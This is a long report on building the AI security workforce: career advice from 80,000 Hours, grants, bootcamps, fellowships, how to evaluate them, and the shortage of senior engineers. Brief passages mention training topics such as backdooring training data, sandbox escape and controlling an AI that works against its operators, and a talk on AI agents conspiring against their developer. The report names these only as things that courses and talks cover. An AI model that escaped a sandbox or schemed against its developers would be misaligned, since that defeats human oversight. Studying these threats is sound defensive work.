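Bloomfield described two routes for readers with no security background. One was a degree in computer science or a similar subject, with some security courses and preferably one in machine learning. The other began on an IT help desk or in a junior programming job, since many people in security had moved from elsewhere in IT. An optional certificate such as CompTIA Security+ might help someone without a degree get a first job.

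Bloomfield preferred defensive jobs to penetration testing for beginners, because defenders see more of how an organisation protects itself and why its staff resist security measures. Most penetration testers work for consultancies and have little say in which clients they work with, so they can't easily focus on organisations they think are important.

Bloomfield advised people to spend their first few years somewhere with good security and experienced colleagues, such as a technology company, a bank, a specialist security firm or a government agency. Small organisations working on important problems often lacked the staff to train newcomers. Once people had the skills, they could look for a job at an AI developer or another organisation whose secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

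This plan took years. A software engineer who moved into a junior security job soon after reading the review might have had about three years' experience by mid-2026. A student who started a three-year degree in autumn 2023 would have only just graduated.

### The 2026 review

By then 80,000 Hours had published its *AI security* review and was telling experienced security professionals to apply for jobs straight away, because most people find it much easier to gain a background in AI than to learn security skills. It said demand was greatest for people who knew infrastructure security, hardware or verification (checking that others are keeping to an agreement about AI).

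Professionals who wanted to explore the field first could go to a conference, take a week-long course or join a fellowship. The Heron AI Security Fellowship, for example, was a four-month, mostly online programme from an organisation that specialises in security careers. It accepted only experienced cybersecurity professionals, who would work on research projects in small teams.

80,000 Hours no longer suggested the help desk or the certificate to beginners. Instead, it advised them to quickly become experts in one narrow subject, such as a way of verifying hardware, or to join a leading research fellowship such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. It considered the work so urgent that people should start as soon as they could.

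| | 2019 essay and form | 2023 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reader | People with a technical background who worry about catastrophic risk | Students, IT workers and other newcomers with a technical knack | Security professionals first, beginners second |
| Entry route | Train in a top security team and register for introductions | Take a degree or junior IT job, then a defensive security job | Apply now and learn about AI on the job or in a short programme |
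| Recommended employers | Large technology companies or perhaps government agencies, then AI projects | Technology, finance, security firms or government, then AI labs and other important organisations | Frontier developers, government AI institutes, research organisations such as RAND, and small AI safety groups |

Bloomfield's 2023 review covered security at any organisation working on an important problem, while the 2026 review covers only AI. It also leaves out many jobs that amount to conventional cybersecurity with AI tools, because plenty of other people already do them. This narrower subject explains part of the change in target reader. The two sets of advice can also be compatible, since a security engineer who followed Bloomfield's advice and spent three years at a bank would now have some of the experience that 80,000 Hours wants.

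The newer advice is less suitable for people who need teaching. In 2023, Bloomfield advised beginners against joining small organisations because they might not find mentors there. In 2026, 80,000 Hours recommended several small organisations and warned that recruits might get little feedback, because their colleagues might know nothing about security. An engineer with ten years' experience can probably manage without a mentor, but someone who has just finished a course may not notice their own mistakes.

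The range of recommended jobs had also grown. By 2026, 80,000 Hours wanted researchers, company founders, policy advisers and trainers as well as engineers to defend frontier developers, so readers could follow its advice without joining a developer's security team.

### The claim that security work carries little risk of harm

Someone who joins a technology company to do good may end up helping it do harm. In 2023, Bloomfield suggested that there "may be less risk" of this in security than in other technology jobs. Bloomfield argued that preventing attacks generally makes the world safer, even if it is unclear whether the company under attack does more good than harm. Much of the damage from a break-in falls on other people, such as customers who trusted the company with private information.

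The argument works well for ordinary data, since even someone who thinks a social media company is bad for the world has a reason to keep its users' messages private. It also applies to the theft of model weights, because a thief who removes a model's safeguards can harm people who have never dealt with the developer.

But the argument compares the same company with and without a break-in, and leaves out what good security allows the company to do. Suppose a security engineer thinks a developer is racing to build dangerous AI. Better defences help the developer protect its lead, reassure investors and win contracts from banks and governments that would not buy from an insecure supplier. If the developer has promised to hold back a powerful model until its defences reach a certain standard, meeting that standard also allows the release. Anyone who would refuse on moral grounds to do research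 for this company can't assume that guarding the research is harmless.

The strength of this objection depends on the kind of security. Software updates and login checks are cheap and good for business, so an engineer who provides them helps the company much as any competent employee does. Protection against states is more likely to slow the company down. DasSarma said that strict measures make research less convenient, and Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of a developer's budget. An engineer who persuades a developer to accept such measures may slow the race a little.

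How much a security hire adds to the company's progress and how much they do to prevent theft both depend on who would otherwise have done the job. If another applicant would have done it almost as well, taking it adds little to progress and does little to prevent theft. If the job would have stayed empty, both effects are larger. The argument that the company would have hired somebody else is therefore no defence either, and people who recommend security careers because the posts are hard to fill have to count all of the help to the company too.

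Chaver, who recommends security work, listed several arguments against it and called them all reasonable. One is that better security may increase other risks, such as concentration of power or a pre-emptive strike. A developer whose technology nobody can steal may gain power that no rival can check, even if it never intended to race. Another is that a truly superintelligent AI would get past any security measure, so people should work only on aligning it. If that is right, a career in AI security would be mostly wasted, though not necessarily harmful.

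Bloomfield also worried about people wasting their careers on "security theatre". Many organisations have security staff mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and it is not unusual for those staff to realise that they are making hardly any difference to the organisation's real defences. An applicant can reduce this risk by finding out whether a company's security chief has ever delayed a product.

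Bloomfield's claim is weaker for national security agencies, which the review also suggested as employers. Some of these agencies break into other people's systems as well as defending their own government's, so an employee may not be able to stay on the defensive side.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the top places to work. It listed the downsides of working in a young field, such as a lack of direction and the chance that nobody will use what you build, but didn't mention helping a company to race. A reader who objects to the race could instead choose verification, which 80,000 Hours also recommended. Verification specialists try to track advanced chips and prove facts about training runs. 80,000 Hours argued that without such checks the United States and China might keep racing because neither could trust the other to stop. The work will be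 of limited use if governments never reach an agreement, but it doesn't give one developer an advantage over the others.

### Security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board

When 80,000 Hours released its podcast compilation on security on 28 March 2025, Wiblin told listeners that its job board listed 825 opportunities, of which 91 (11%) were security-related jobs, from junior to senior. That was a large share for a career that 80,000 Hours had made a priority only two years earlier. The count includes every kind of organisation on the board, and Wiblin did not say how many of the jobs were at AI developers.

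No later count on the same basis seems to be public. The analysis of three years of adverts, up to March 2026, found security skills in nearly half of those from six AI developers. But that figure covers only a few companies over a long period, while Wiblin counted every vacancy open on a single day, so the difference between 11% and nearly half isn't evidence of growth. Both figures show that 80,000 Hours had security vacancies to offer its readers, but not how many of those readers got the jobs.

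### Grants to people changing careers

People who wanted to retrain could apply for funding. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* includes, among its examples of people the funder might support, a software engineer who wants to spend three months studying for security certificates and eventually work for an organisation that reduces global catastrophic risk. Applicants can be at any career stage and in any country. Coefficient Giving also refers them to 80,000 Hours' list of promising careers, so the 2023 promotion may have made it easier to get money for security training.

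Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, reports in *Support for Career Development and Transitions* that this support totaled $5,041,645 from 2022 to 2024. It doesn't break the total down by field, so security careers may have received a small or large part of it.

Open Philanthropy also recorded $4,830,145 in early-career scholarships for 2022. The career-transition programme used to be an early-career programme, so adding the two totals may count some scholarships twice. Separate biosecurity scholarships totalled $2,426,491 in 2022 and $352,312 in 2023. Future security engineers could apply to the general programme, in competition with lawyers, biologists and machine-learning students.

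Coefficient Giving profiles four people it supported, none of whom went on to protect an AI developer's systems. Alexandra Souly came closest. She left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in machine learning and joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where she now tests whether frontier models show signs of misalignment. The other three work on biosecurity tests for AI, technical AI governance, and law. A funder is likely to profile its most successful recipients, so these four cases are very weak evidence of how many others went into security.

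The profiles contain one useful estimate of counterfactual impact. Bryce Cai, who now works on biosecurity tests, thought he would have moved into AI safety without the grant, but several months later.

Adam Gleave reached a similar conclusion about doctoral students when he helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to people and projects in the effective altruism community. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), he wrote that the fund rarely changed the direction of a student's career, because most talented people could find money elsewhere, and that it usually just helped them start sooner. The same may apply to security training, which many large employers pay for.

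That 2021 report lists 27 grants totaling about $1.65 million. None of the descriptions mentions information security, although the fund's managers worked in the community that Zabel and Muehlhauser had addressed two years earlier. The reason may be a lack of suitable applicants as much as a lack of interest from the managers.

A later report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes at least one grant that was clearly for security training. In June 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave an anonymous person $8,589 for a course from SANS, a company that trains security professionals. The fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over the sixteen months that the report covers. But 52 of the recipients, with grants worth $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish any details, so nobody outside it can tell how many people it paid to study security. About 45% of the fund's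 money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so it was not a fully independent backer. A new Transformative AI Fund has since replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

### Grants to organisations

Some organisations received much larger sums. According to Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs*, the funder recommended $6.8 million in February 2024 for the company now called Irregular, which develops software and analysis to reduce the security risks of new technologies. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* records $1.84 million for Ladish's nonprofit, which studies how AI's growing skill at hacking and deception could lead to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of some smaller grants give no date, but Longterm Wiki's *Wavefront Security* and another entry in that outside database supply dates for two of them.

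| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | $6,800,000 over two years | February 2024 | Security software and analysis | Open Philanthropy |
| Palisade Research | $1,843,463 | May 2025 | General support | Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford | $264,666 over two years | November 2024 | A project on protecting advanced AI from cyber theft | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
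| Conjecture | $223,134 | After May 2023 | A four-week AI security course for 20 people | Good Ventures |
| Wavefront Security | $206,464 | September 2024 | Subsidised security services for nonprofits | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
| Effective Altruism Israel | $139,228 | Unknown | A pilot programme to develop security talent | Open Philanthropy |

These six grants total about $9.5 million. Only the grants to Conjecture, a London AI company, and Effective Altruism Israel were specifically for training people in security. Those two total $362,362, less than 4% of the money and roughly the annual base salary Anthropic offered a single detection engineer. The table is incomplete and omits, for example, an earlier grant to Palisade and Open Philanthropy's support for the launch of Heron. But it suggests that the funder put far more money into security research and tools than into teaching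 newcomers.

Conjecture's grant comes to about $11,000 per participant, and it is unclear how much of the course would have gone ahead without it. Caleb Parikh, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, raised this problem about a different grant to Conjecture, for a workshop with Japanese researchers. Organisations with flexible funds have a reason to ask donors to pay for their most appealing project, which they might have run anyway, and spend their own money on something else. Bergal and colleagues recorded that Parikh cut the estimated value of the workshop grant to about a quarter because of this problem and some concerns about Conjecture's leadership.

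In 2023, a reader of Bloomfield's review had proposed a specialist service that organisations could share, and the Wavefront grant was for something close to that. Such a service may be a cheaper way to protect ten small nonprofits than persuading ten people to retrain, but it adds nobody to a frontier developer's security team.

Some grants may even have helped experienced people work elsewhere. In early 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $98,000 for Ladish to start Palisade, which planned to assess the risks of AI and explain them to the public, developers and governments. Ladish had already left Anthropic, so the grant did not take him from its security team, but it funded someone with rare experience of defending an AI developer to work outside one. That may well have been the better use of his time if his warnings led several developers to improve their security.

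Other funders have published less about their spending. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* mentions a past grant for using practice attacks to train professionals to secure companies' language-model services. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports grants of $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview, a philanthropic adviser, offers its detailed report on the grants to people considering a gift of more than $100,000, so the public can't tell how much of the money, if any, went to security.

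In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser mainly hoped to get people who already worried about the risks of AI to learn security. Chaver, who later surveyed the field, wrote that the funder Coefficient Giving wanted to support work such as teaching security engineers about those risks. Its interests had moved in the same direction as 80,000 Hours' advice.

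## Training programmes and conferences

Advice and grants can get people interested in security work, but most also need skills and contacts before a developer will hire them. From 2023, people in or close to the AI safety community ran a book club, conferences, bootcamps and fellowships to provide both. The organisers published plenty about who they wanted to attract and what they would teach, but very little about what participants did afterwards.

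### Jason Clinton's book club

In spring 2023 Jason Clinton, who led a security team for Google's Chrome browser and by August was Anthropic's chief information security officer, invited effective altruists to an online book club. The book, a free download, explains how Google builds secure and reliable systems. Members would discuss two chapters in a one-hour video call every fortnight from 1 April, for about 11 meetings over 22 weeks. Clinton expected each pair of chapters to take one or two hours to read, so the whole course would take between 22 and 33 hours, including the calls.

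The club was for engineers with about three years' experience of real systems. When asked which parts would be too hard for recent graduates, Clinton said all of it would be, because the discussions would apply the book's ideas to working systems and organisations. Someone with a master's degree in computer science but no job experience might just be able to keep up.

Clinton had already used the book at Google, in an 18-month programme that turned general software engineers into security engineers. The reading made up the first five months of theory. Trainees also practised on their own and sat in on security reviews. Clinton reported that the programme had worked, but its trainees were already on the team and had experienced colleagues to learn from. A book club could offer only the reading and discussion. Clinton called it a significant first step but warned that it was not enough for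 a career change.

People signed up from the United States, Britain and Australia. Ladish praised the group in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, so it evidently went ahead. There seems to be no public record of how many people finished or whether any moved into security. Two readers asked in the comments how the first round had gone, but nobody answered there.

### The AI Security Forum

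Ladish also mentioned a gathering of about 100 people at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. He almost certainly meant the half-day Existential InfoSec Forum on 10 August 2023. According to AI Security Forum's *X-InfoSec Forum ‘23*, the forum took place near the conference but had no official connection with it. Wim van der Schoot, who had prompted Clinton to start the book club, ran it. Clinton was one of the speakers, and the planned workshops included one on defending against states and another on building a security career.

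The organisers of the Existential InfoSec Forum wanted to attract security professionals and policy specialists, as well as software engineers who hoped to find a security job relevant to existential risk within two years. The two years ended in August 2025, and no follow-up appears to have been published. A reader asked under *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum* how the event had gone, but received no reply.

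About 100 people attended in 2023. Rogers-Smith (2024), in *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24, a 1-day pre-DEFCON event*, estimated that 30–40% of them worked at AI developers and research organisations, and only about 15% at other technology companies such as Microsoft and Intel. Those other companies are the most likely to employ experienced security engineers, so the event seems to have connected people already in the field more than it brought in new ones. Such connections can be useful, since a developer's security engineer may learn more from talking to a rival's engineer than from reading a report.

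The event became the AI Security Forum and grew. Its organisers planned for about 180 people in August 2024 and about 200 in August 2025. By then the talks were for specialists. Clinton described how Anthropic had reached the third level of its safety policy, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, spoke about AI agents that might conspire against their developer. The 2025 programme had no workshop on finding a job, although one speaker was due to discuss where more people were needed. There seems to be no public page for a Las Vegas forum in 2026.

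That programme lists van der Schoot, an organiser, as a security engineer at Anthropic. This is one of the few visible moves from these events into a frontier developer's security team, but the programme does not show whether the forum helped van der Schoot get the job.

Ladish had argued that developers could not reach SL5 without government help. The forum's Washington meetings addressed that problem, so it would be unfair to judge them by how many people they placed in security jobs. The first meeting, on 9 July 2025, had about 150 participants, and its listed speakers included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Don Beyer. Participants could attend workshops on protecting hardware, protecting model weights and cooperation between companies and government. The organisers scheduled another, invitation-only meeting for 18 June 2026.

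A security trainer who took part in 2023, and who had worked for Australia's cyber intelligence agency, thought that events like these had left an important gap. In a 2026 essay, *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, the trainer recalled that the forum was the first time they had seen more than a handful of AI security people in one room. But the trainer wrote that security professionals who became worried about advanced AI still struggled to work out what to do next, because most of the openings they found involved compliance or protecting ordinary companies' AI tools. The essay is weak evidence on its own, because the trainer sells courses on the subject and LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the essay under a rule against AI-written text.

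### Heron's advice and fellowship

Heron's career advisers try to help people decide what to do next, and Chaver recommends them to those with the skills the field most lacks. Heron does not appear to have published how many people it has advised or where they went.

Heron's four-month fellowship suits people who already have jobs. According to the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* listing, fellows choose to work between 8 and 30 hours a week, or roughly 140 to 520 hours in all. They receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete, far too little to replace a security engineer's salary. Applicants need a strong background in security or cryptography but no AI experience. Another listing, *AI Security Fellowship*, includes the security of AI infrastructure and attacks on models among its topics.

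Each team should finish with a publishable result, a working prototype or a technical report. Fellows can therefore contribute to AI security without changing jobs, so counting only new jobs would miss that work. Applications for one round closed around the start of 2026, so its fellows have had little time to change careers.

### Bootcamps for newcomers and professionals

The AI Security Bootcamp changed its audience almost completely between its first two rounds. The first ran in London from 4 to 29 August 2025 and was for AI safety researchers and engineers who knew machine learning but were new to security. It is probably the four-week course for which Conjecture received a grant, since the programme's founder worked there. According to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, participants would spend most of each day working in pairs on exercises. They would start with networks and cryptography,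 move on to the chips and software that AI runs on, and then study attacks such as hiding a backdoor in training data. In the last week they would build a defence or reproduce a known attack with a mentor's help.

The second round was a seven-day course in Singapore in April 2026 for professionals with at least five years' practical security experience. *Applications Open AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* advertised 10 to 12 places, with no knowledge of AI required beyond some preparatory reading. The organisers selected participants by application form, a short exercise and an interview, and favoured those interested in the risks of frontier AI. The course covered attacks on chatbots, ways for a program to escape a sandbox, the physical security of data centres, and methods of controlling an AI that works against its operators.

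Bootcamp participants included security professionals from Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, IBM and Niantic, and doctoral researchers from Cambridge and Berkeley, according to *AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, the notice for a public event held that week. The bootcamp could therefore attract experienced people from large companies. But they already held these positions when they arrived, so the list isn't evidence that the course led to jobs.

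The AI Security Forum designed a separate bootcamp for people without a security background. Its *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* describes a free course of two to six weeks that covers one protective measure each day. Participants usually begin with a famous break-in that the measure might have prevented, then spend the day setting up the measure themselves. On one day, for example, they study the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA and learn to tie login details to a particular device, so that a thief cannot use them from another machine. The course description gives no dates, and it is unclear whether the bootcamp has run.

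### Security research in MATS and at Anthropic

80,000 Hours recommended the MATS research fellowship to beginners, but the fellowship's security track is less open to them. MATS's *Systems Security* asks for "real depth" in systems or security work and says strong candidates have come from company security teams, chip design, cryptography and government. The autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. It pays fellows $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel.

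Some fellows do work close to that of a developer's security team. MATS's *Keri Warr* describes a group led by an Anthropic security engineer that develops ways to reach SL4 and SL5, such as tools for spotting disloyal insiders. Applicants must have some experience of software engineering, security and machine learning, and preferably know two well. Other fellows look for side channels, which are unintended leaks of information. For instance, a chip's power use may reveal something about the data it is processing.

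At least one fellow has helped produce work that developers could use. The first version of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, lists Yoav Tzfati as the MATS fellow. Being credited on a publication is stronger evidence of a contribution than attending a programme, but it doesn't show how much of the work would have happened without the fellowship.

Anthropic runs its own fellowship with a security stream. Fellows do four months of full-time research, mostly on public systems, with an Anthropic mentor and a stipend of $3,850 a week. Anthropic says it will consider applicants regardless of experience, but the stream particularly suits those who have done penetration testing or reported software flaws.

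### Attendance, learning and placement

Organisers can show interest through high attendance, learning through evidence that participants can do something they could not do before, and placement through records of who took a relevant job afterwards. The table lists what the organisers appear to have published on each.

| Programme | Attendance | Learning | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book club | Sign-ups from three countries, no total | Nothing | Nothing |
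| AI Security Forum | About 100 in Las Vegas in 2023 and 150 in Washington in 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Heron | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Security Bootcamp | Employers and universities of the 2026 group | Nothing | Nothing |
| MATS, all subjects | About 120 offers for summer 2026 | 32 of 123 surveyed alumni credited it with improving their skills | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety or security |
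| Anthropic Fellows, all subjects | No total | Over 80% of one group wrote papers | 25–50% of earlier fellows received full-time offers |

Only the two large fellowships have published placement figures, and neither gives a separate figure for security. The MATS figure comes from *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an advert for a later round. That figure includes both alignment researchers and people who protect model weights, and most MATS fellows have not specialised in security.

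Anthropic's figure is closer to a count of hires, but it counts job offers and covers earlier groups of fellows, most or all of whom were safety researchers. An earlier version of the advert gave the figure as over 40%. The fellowship works as a long job trial, so Anthropic might have hired some of these people anyway.

In the MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 people named research or technical skill as something that had helped, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 named professional contacts and 21 named a mentor's reference. Replying was voluntary, and the survey's analysts warned that the most successful alumni were more likely to take part. A programme that mainly improves CVs and contacts can change who gets a job without making anyone better at it, though this may still be worthwhile if employers would otherwise overlook good people.

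### Testing whether a programme worked

Suppose a bootcamp fills its 12 places from 40 qualified applicants. Two years later, six of the 12 participants (50%) have security jobs at AI developers, as do 11 of the 28 applicants it turned away (39%). The organisers count six successes, but the bootcamp probably added about one person.

This comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start. This similarity matters most for courses that admit experienced professionals, many of whom could get a job at a developer without any course. The simplest solution is to choose the 12 at random from the 40. Organisers who dislike lotteries can compare the people they only just accepted with those they only just rejected, since a tiny difference in application scores is unlikely to affect someone's career much.

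MATS has the records to compare applicants just above and just below its screening cut-off. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and after an initial screening the top 600 or so by score went on to apply to individual mentors. An applicant ranked 590th was probably much like one ranked 610th. But passing the cut-off gave people only a chance of a place. If one in ten of those just above it became fellows, and the fellowship raised each fellow's chance of a security job by 30 percentage points, the share of people getting security jobs would differ by only three points between the two groups. A few dozen people in each group would be too few to detect that reliably.

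An evaluator could instead compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first on that mentor's waiting list. Nearly all of those accepted would have attended, but mentors might have chosen them for qualities that also impress employers.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. Some rejected applicants will therefore attend a later round, or go to Heron or a bootcamp instead. Dropping them from a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would remove some of the most determined people from the rejected group only. The evaluator should keep them in that group and record any later training.

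Small programmes have too few participants to show reliably whether they improve placement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in placement from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, an evaluator needs about 97 people in each group. A bootcamp with 12 places would have to run about eight times to fill one group. Organisers could reach that number sooner by asking the same questions and pooling their results.

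Organisers should put those questions to everyone, including people who ignore the first email, and ask what job they had before the course as well as after. Otherwise, a Meta engineer who attends a course and returns to the same job might count as a placement at an AI developer. To measure learning, organisers could give both groups a test server with hidden weaknesses before and after the course and count how many they find and fix.

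Even a good comparison can overstate the benefit to developers, because some participants may take jobs that rejected applicants would otherwise have got. An evaluator would also need to ask hiring managers whether they had another acceptable candidate and how much worse that candidate would have been.

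## The shortage of senior people and the time it takes to train them

Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who could work out what a foreign intelligence service might try next. That ability usually takes years of work on real systems to develop, while a course can teach someone to set up a login system or read a log in a few weeks. People can take up this work because they want to protect AI, but their enthusiasm does little to shorten the time they need to learn it.

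### The job the 2019 authors had in mind

One commenter on the 2019 essay could not see why hiring was so hard, having hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. The commenter thought that someone who could encrypt a company's cloud servers, or even protect an unusual cloud setup, was probably available for $200 an hour or more. The commenter guessed that the authors wanted people who could invent new cryptography, but asked whether ordinary junior staff were scarce too.

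One author replied that the main roles were closer to a "security officer". This person would work out who might attack an organisation dealing with catastrophic risk, plausibly including a state that had singled it out, and would develop partly custom systems to stop them. The officer would also find out how much inconvenience colleagues could tolerate, and perhaps train them. The officer might also need to protect an unusual cloud setup, but could pay somebody else to do it. New cryptography would sometimes help, but it was not the typical need. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, who had not met its needs.

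The reply narrows the claimed shortage to people who can decide which procedures a threat calls for. An employer may have nobody who can do this even if it can easily find people to carry out a known procedure. Counts of all unfilled security jobs are therefore poor evidence about the role that Open Philanthropy could not fill.

One reader of Jarrah Bloomfield's *80,000 Hours career review* had worked in security for more than six years, in the Israeli military and two start-ups. This reader wanted more heads of security who could tell a chief executive that stealing all the company's intellectual property would cost about $100,000, find cheap ways to raise that price, and recognise other people who understood security. Bloomfield agreed, but replied that mostly senior people can do this, that the industry has too few of them, and that effective altruists tend to be early or midway through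 their careers. Most of the readers the 2019 essay could easily reach were therefore years away from being able to do the job.

### How security engineers learn judgement

The same two people disagreed about air gaps, and their disagreement shows the value of experience. An air gap separates a network from all others so that nobody can break in over the internet. The reader wanted organisations with powerful AI to use air gaps. Bloomfield had discussed the idea with experts on industrial control systems, who advised against it because employees need to move data and end up carrying it on infected USB sticks. Bloomfield also thought air gaps were impractical because AI research needs so much outside data. The reader, however, had worked on an air-gapped military network where the computers rejected USB drives and people moved data by an approved procedure.

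A beginner can learn what an air gap is in a minute, but would struggle to predict how well one would work at an AI developer, because that depends on how researchers behave when a rule slows them down. Engineers learn this by introducing a rule, watching colleagues get round it and trying again. Each attempt may take months, and engineers may wait years for a serious intrusion to test their defences.

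Newcomers also need supervision, because a mistake in an access rule can lock out a research team or expose a model's weights. If each newcomer takes up five hours of an experienced engineer's time a week, four newcomers take up 20 hours. That is 5% of the working time of a team of ten experienced engineers on 40-hour weeks, but half the working time of an organisation's only security specialist.

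Many employers don't provide this supervision. ISC2 (2025), a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 929 managers who hire junior security staff and found that half of their organisations offered no mentoring. Common reasons were a lack of people able or willing to mentor (36%) and a lack of time (32%). ASIS International (2024) reported that more than 30% of security teams in an earlier ISC2 survey had no entry-level staff, and that smaller organisations were behind larger ones in creating junior jobs.

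Trust is another obstacle. People learn most by working on the systems that most need protection, but careful developers give as few people as possible access to their model weights. New recruits can practise on a test server, but it holds nothing a spy would want. Some government work also requires a security clearance, and 80,000 Hours advises that being able to get one keeps important options open.

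Few security jobs give people practice defending against states. Bloomfield observed that many companies and security professionals explicitly do not try to do so. Someone could spend ten years protecting a retailer from card thieves without ever looking for a foreign intelligence agency on the network. Some people in industry do have this experience, since Clinton's team at Google worked on threats from well-resourced intruders and disloyal insiders. But it is found mostly at employers that states already want to steal from.

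### The mid-career engineers Chaver wanted

Abbey Chaver's review for Coefficient Giving says more about which experience is scarce. Chaver thought work on securing AI infrastructure was most short of three groups:

- **Mid-career security engineers** who have worked at frontier developers, the largest cloud companies or national security agencies.
- **AI infrastructure specialists** who know in depth the software and hardware on which AI models run.
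- **Advocates** who can write technical standards or persuade governments and companies to adopt them.

Chaver wants people with these backgrounds for two reasons. New defences from research groups and start-ups are useful only if frontier developers can adopt them, so the designers need to know how a developer works. They also need people who can attack a system as skilfully as a state would, to test whether the defences work. A course can introduce these subjects, but it cannot give someone five years of experience at a developer or an intelligence agency.

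Chaver estimated that only about 120 people had significantly advanced this work, but described the investigation as relatively shallow and the conclusions as personal opinions. The shortage also covers nonprofits, start-ups and policy groups, so it doesn't show that frontier developers had vacancies they could not fill. 80,000 Hours also found far more junior than senior people in AI security, and concluded that anyone able to direct juniors well would be especially useful. This supports Chaver's view, though Chaver's organisation and 80,000 Hours work closely together.

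Chaver lists frontier developers both as places that need this experience and as places where people gain it. If a nonprofit hires an engineer from Anthropic, the nonprofit gains experience that Anthropic loses. The total supply of experienced people grows only when a developer, cloud company or agency hires people without the experience and keeps them long enough to acquire it.

### How long the training takes

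Jason Clinton's work at Google gives a rough idea of how long training takes. His book club was for engineers with about three years' experience, and his programme for turning software engineers into security engineers took 18 months. The table applies both figures to two people who decided to enter security in April 2023, when the club began and 80,000 Hours made the field a priority. The last row uses a job advert, Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025, updated August 2026), in which the company prefers candidates with at least seven years in security or security-focused software engineering.

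| Stage | Beginner | Engineer with three years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to enter security | April 2023 | April 2023 |
| Has three years of engineering | April 2026 | Already has them |
| Finishes an 18-month conversion | October 2027 | October 2024 |
| Has seven years in security, counting the conversion | April 2033 | April 2030 |

In December 2026, the beginner is still ten months from finishing, while the engineer has had more than two years to practise, still well short of the seven years Anthropic prefers for a senior post. A beginner who starts now would finish converting in June 2031.

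Routine work takes much less time to learn. In ISC2's survey of hiring managers, 81% thought an entry-level recruit could learn to handle tasks independently in less than a year, and about three quarters put the cost of training at under $5,000. But only 18% thought an entry-level person could handle cloud security tasks, and AI developers depend heavily on the cloud. All the managers already had junior staff, so the survey left out employers who had given up on training them, and ISC2 sells an entry-level certificate. The figures are still a good reason not to apply the table to every job. Someone might be useful monitoring alerts within nine months but need years more before they could design a defence against attacks by a state.

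Exceptional people may also need less time. In *Security Labs Engineer* (2026), a job advert for a team that runs risky experiments, Anthropic says it cares less about years of experience than about what someone has built. Among other things, the team studies what it would take to defend against the most capable state attackers. Applicants need deep knowledge of at least one field that most software engineers never touch, such as hardware security, cryptography or the core of an operating system. A brilliant 25-year-old who has spent ten years reverse-engineering firmware might qualify.

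Anthropic also calls genuine concern about where AI is heading the most important item on its list for this job. This supports Zabel and Muehlhauser's hope that such concern would make recruits more valuable, at least to one developer. But the company also asks for technical depth, so a worried beginner would still have to acquire it.

### What AI is doing to junior security jobs

People usually begin those years on an alert desk. Junior analysts look through automatic warnings, dismiss the false ones and pass the rest to a senior colleague, whose decisions they gradually learn to predict. AI tools now do much of this sorting. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies the problem that the work AI automates first is the work through which analysts learned judgment.

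Many security professionals think AI is reducing the need for beginners. In ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 56% of 856 professionals surveyed in May 2026 thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level jobs over the past year, and 12% thought it had increased it. Over half also believed AI was creating new kinds of entry-level job. In a mid-2025 survey (ISC2, 2025), 44% agreed that AI security tools had not yet affected their organisation's security hiring, and 21% disagreed. The two surveys can't be used to measure a trend, because they asked different questions and the later one included only people who use AI at work.

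Job adverts have changed less than these opinions suggest. Cisco compared security adverts in the G7 countries from October 2025 to March 2026 with those from the same months a year earlier. Adverts with a senior title rose by 65.0%, those with a junior title by 5.9%, and all security adverts by 9.5%. Junior hiring was therefore weak but had not collapsed. The comparison between senior and junior roles covers only a small share of the adverts, since 6.7% had a senior title and 0.7% a junior one. The other 92.6% had titles that didn't make their seniority clear.

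Employers find senior people much harder to hire than entry-level staff. In SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters, 27% said posts requiring at least 15 years' experience were the hardest to fill, while 4% said entry-level posts were. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer. Only 16% reported that AI had led them to cut staff, but among organisations whose roles had changed, the most common reductions were in analyst jobs, where security careers traditionally start. SANS sells training, so it benefits when employers worry about skills, but the difference between senior and junior posts is large.

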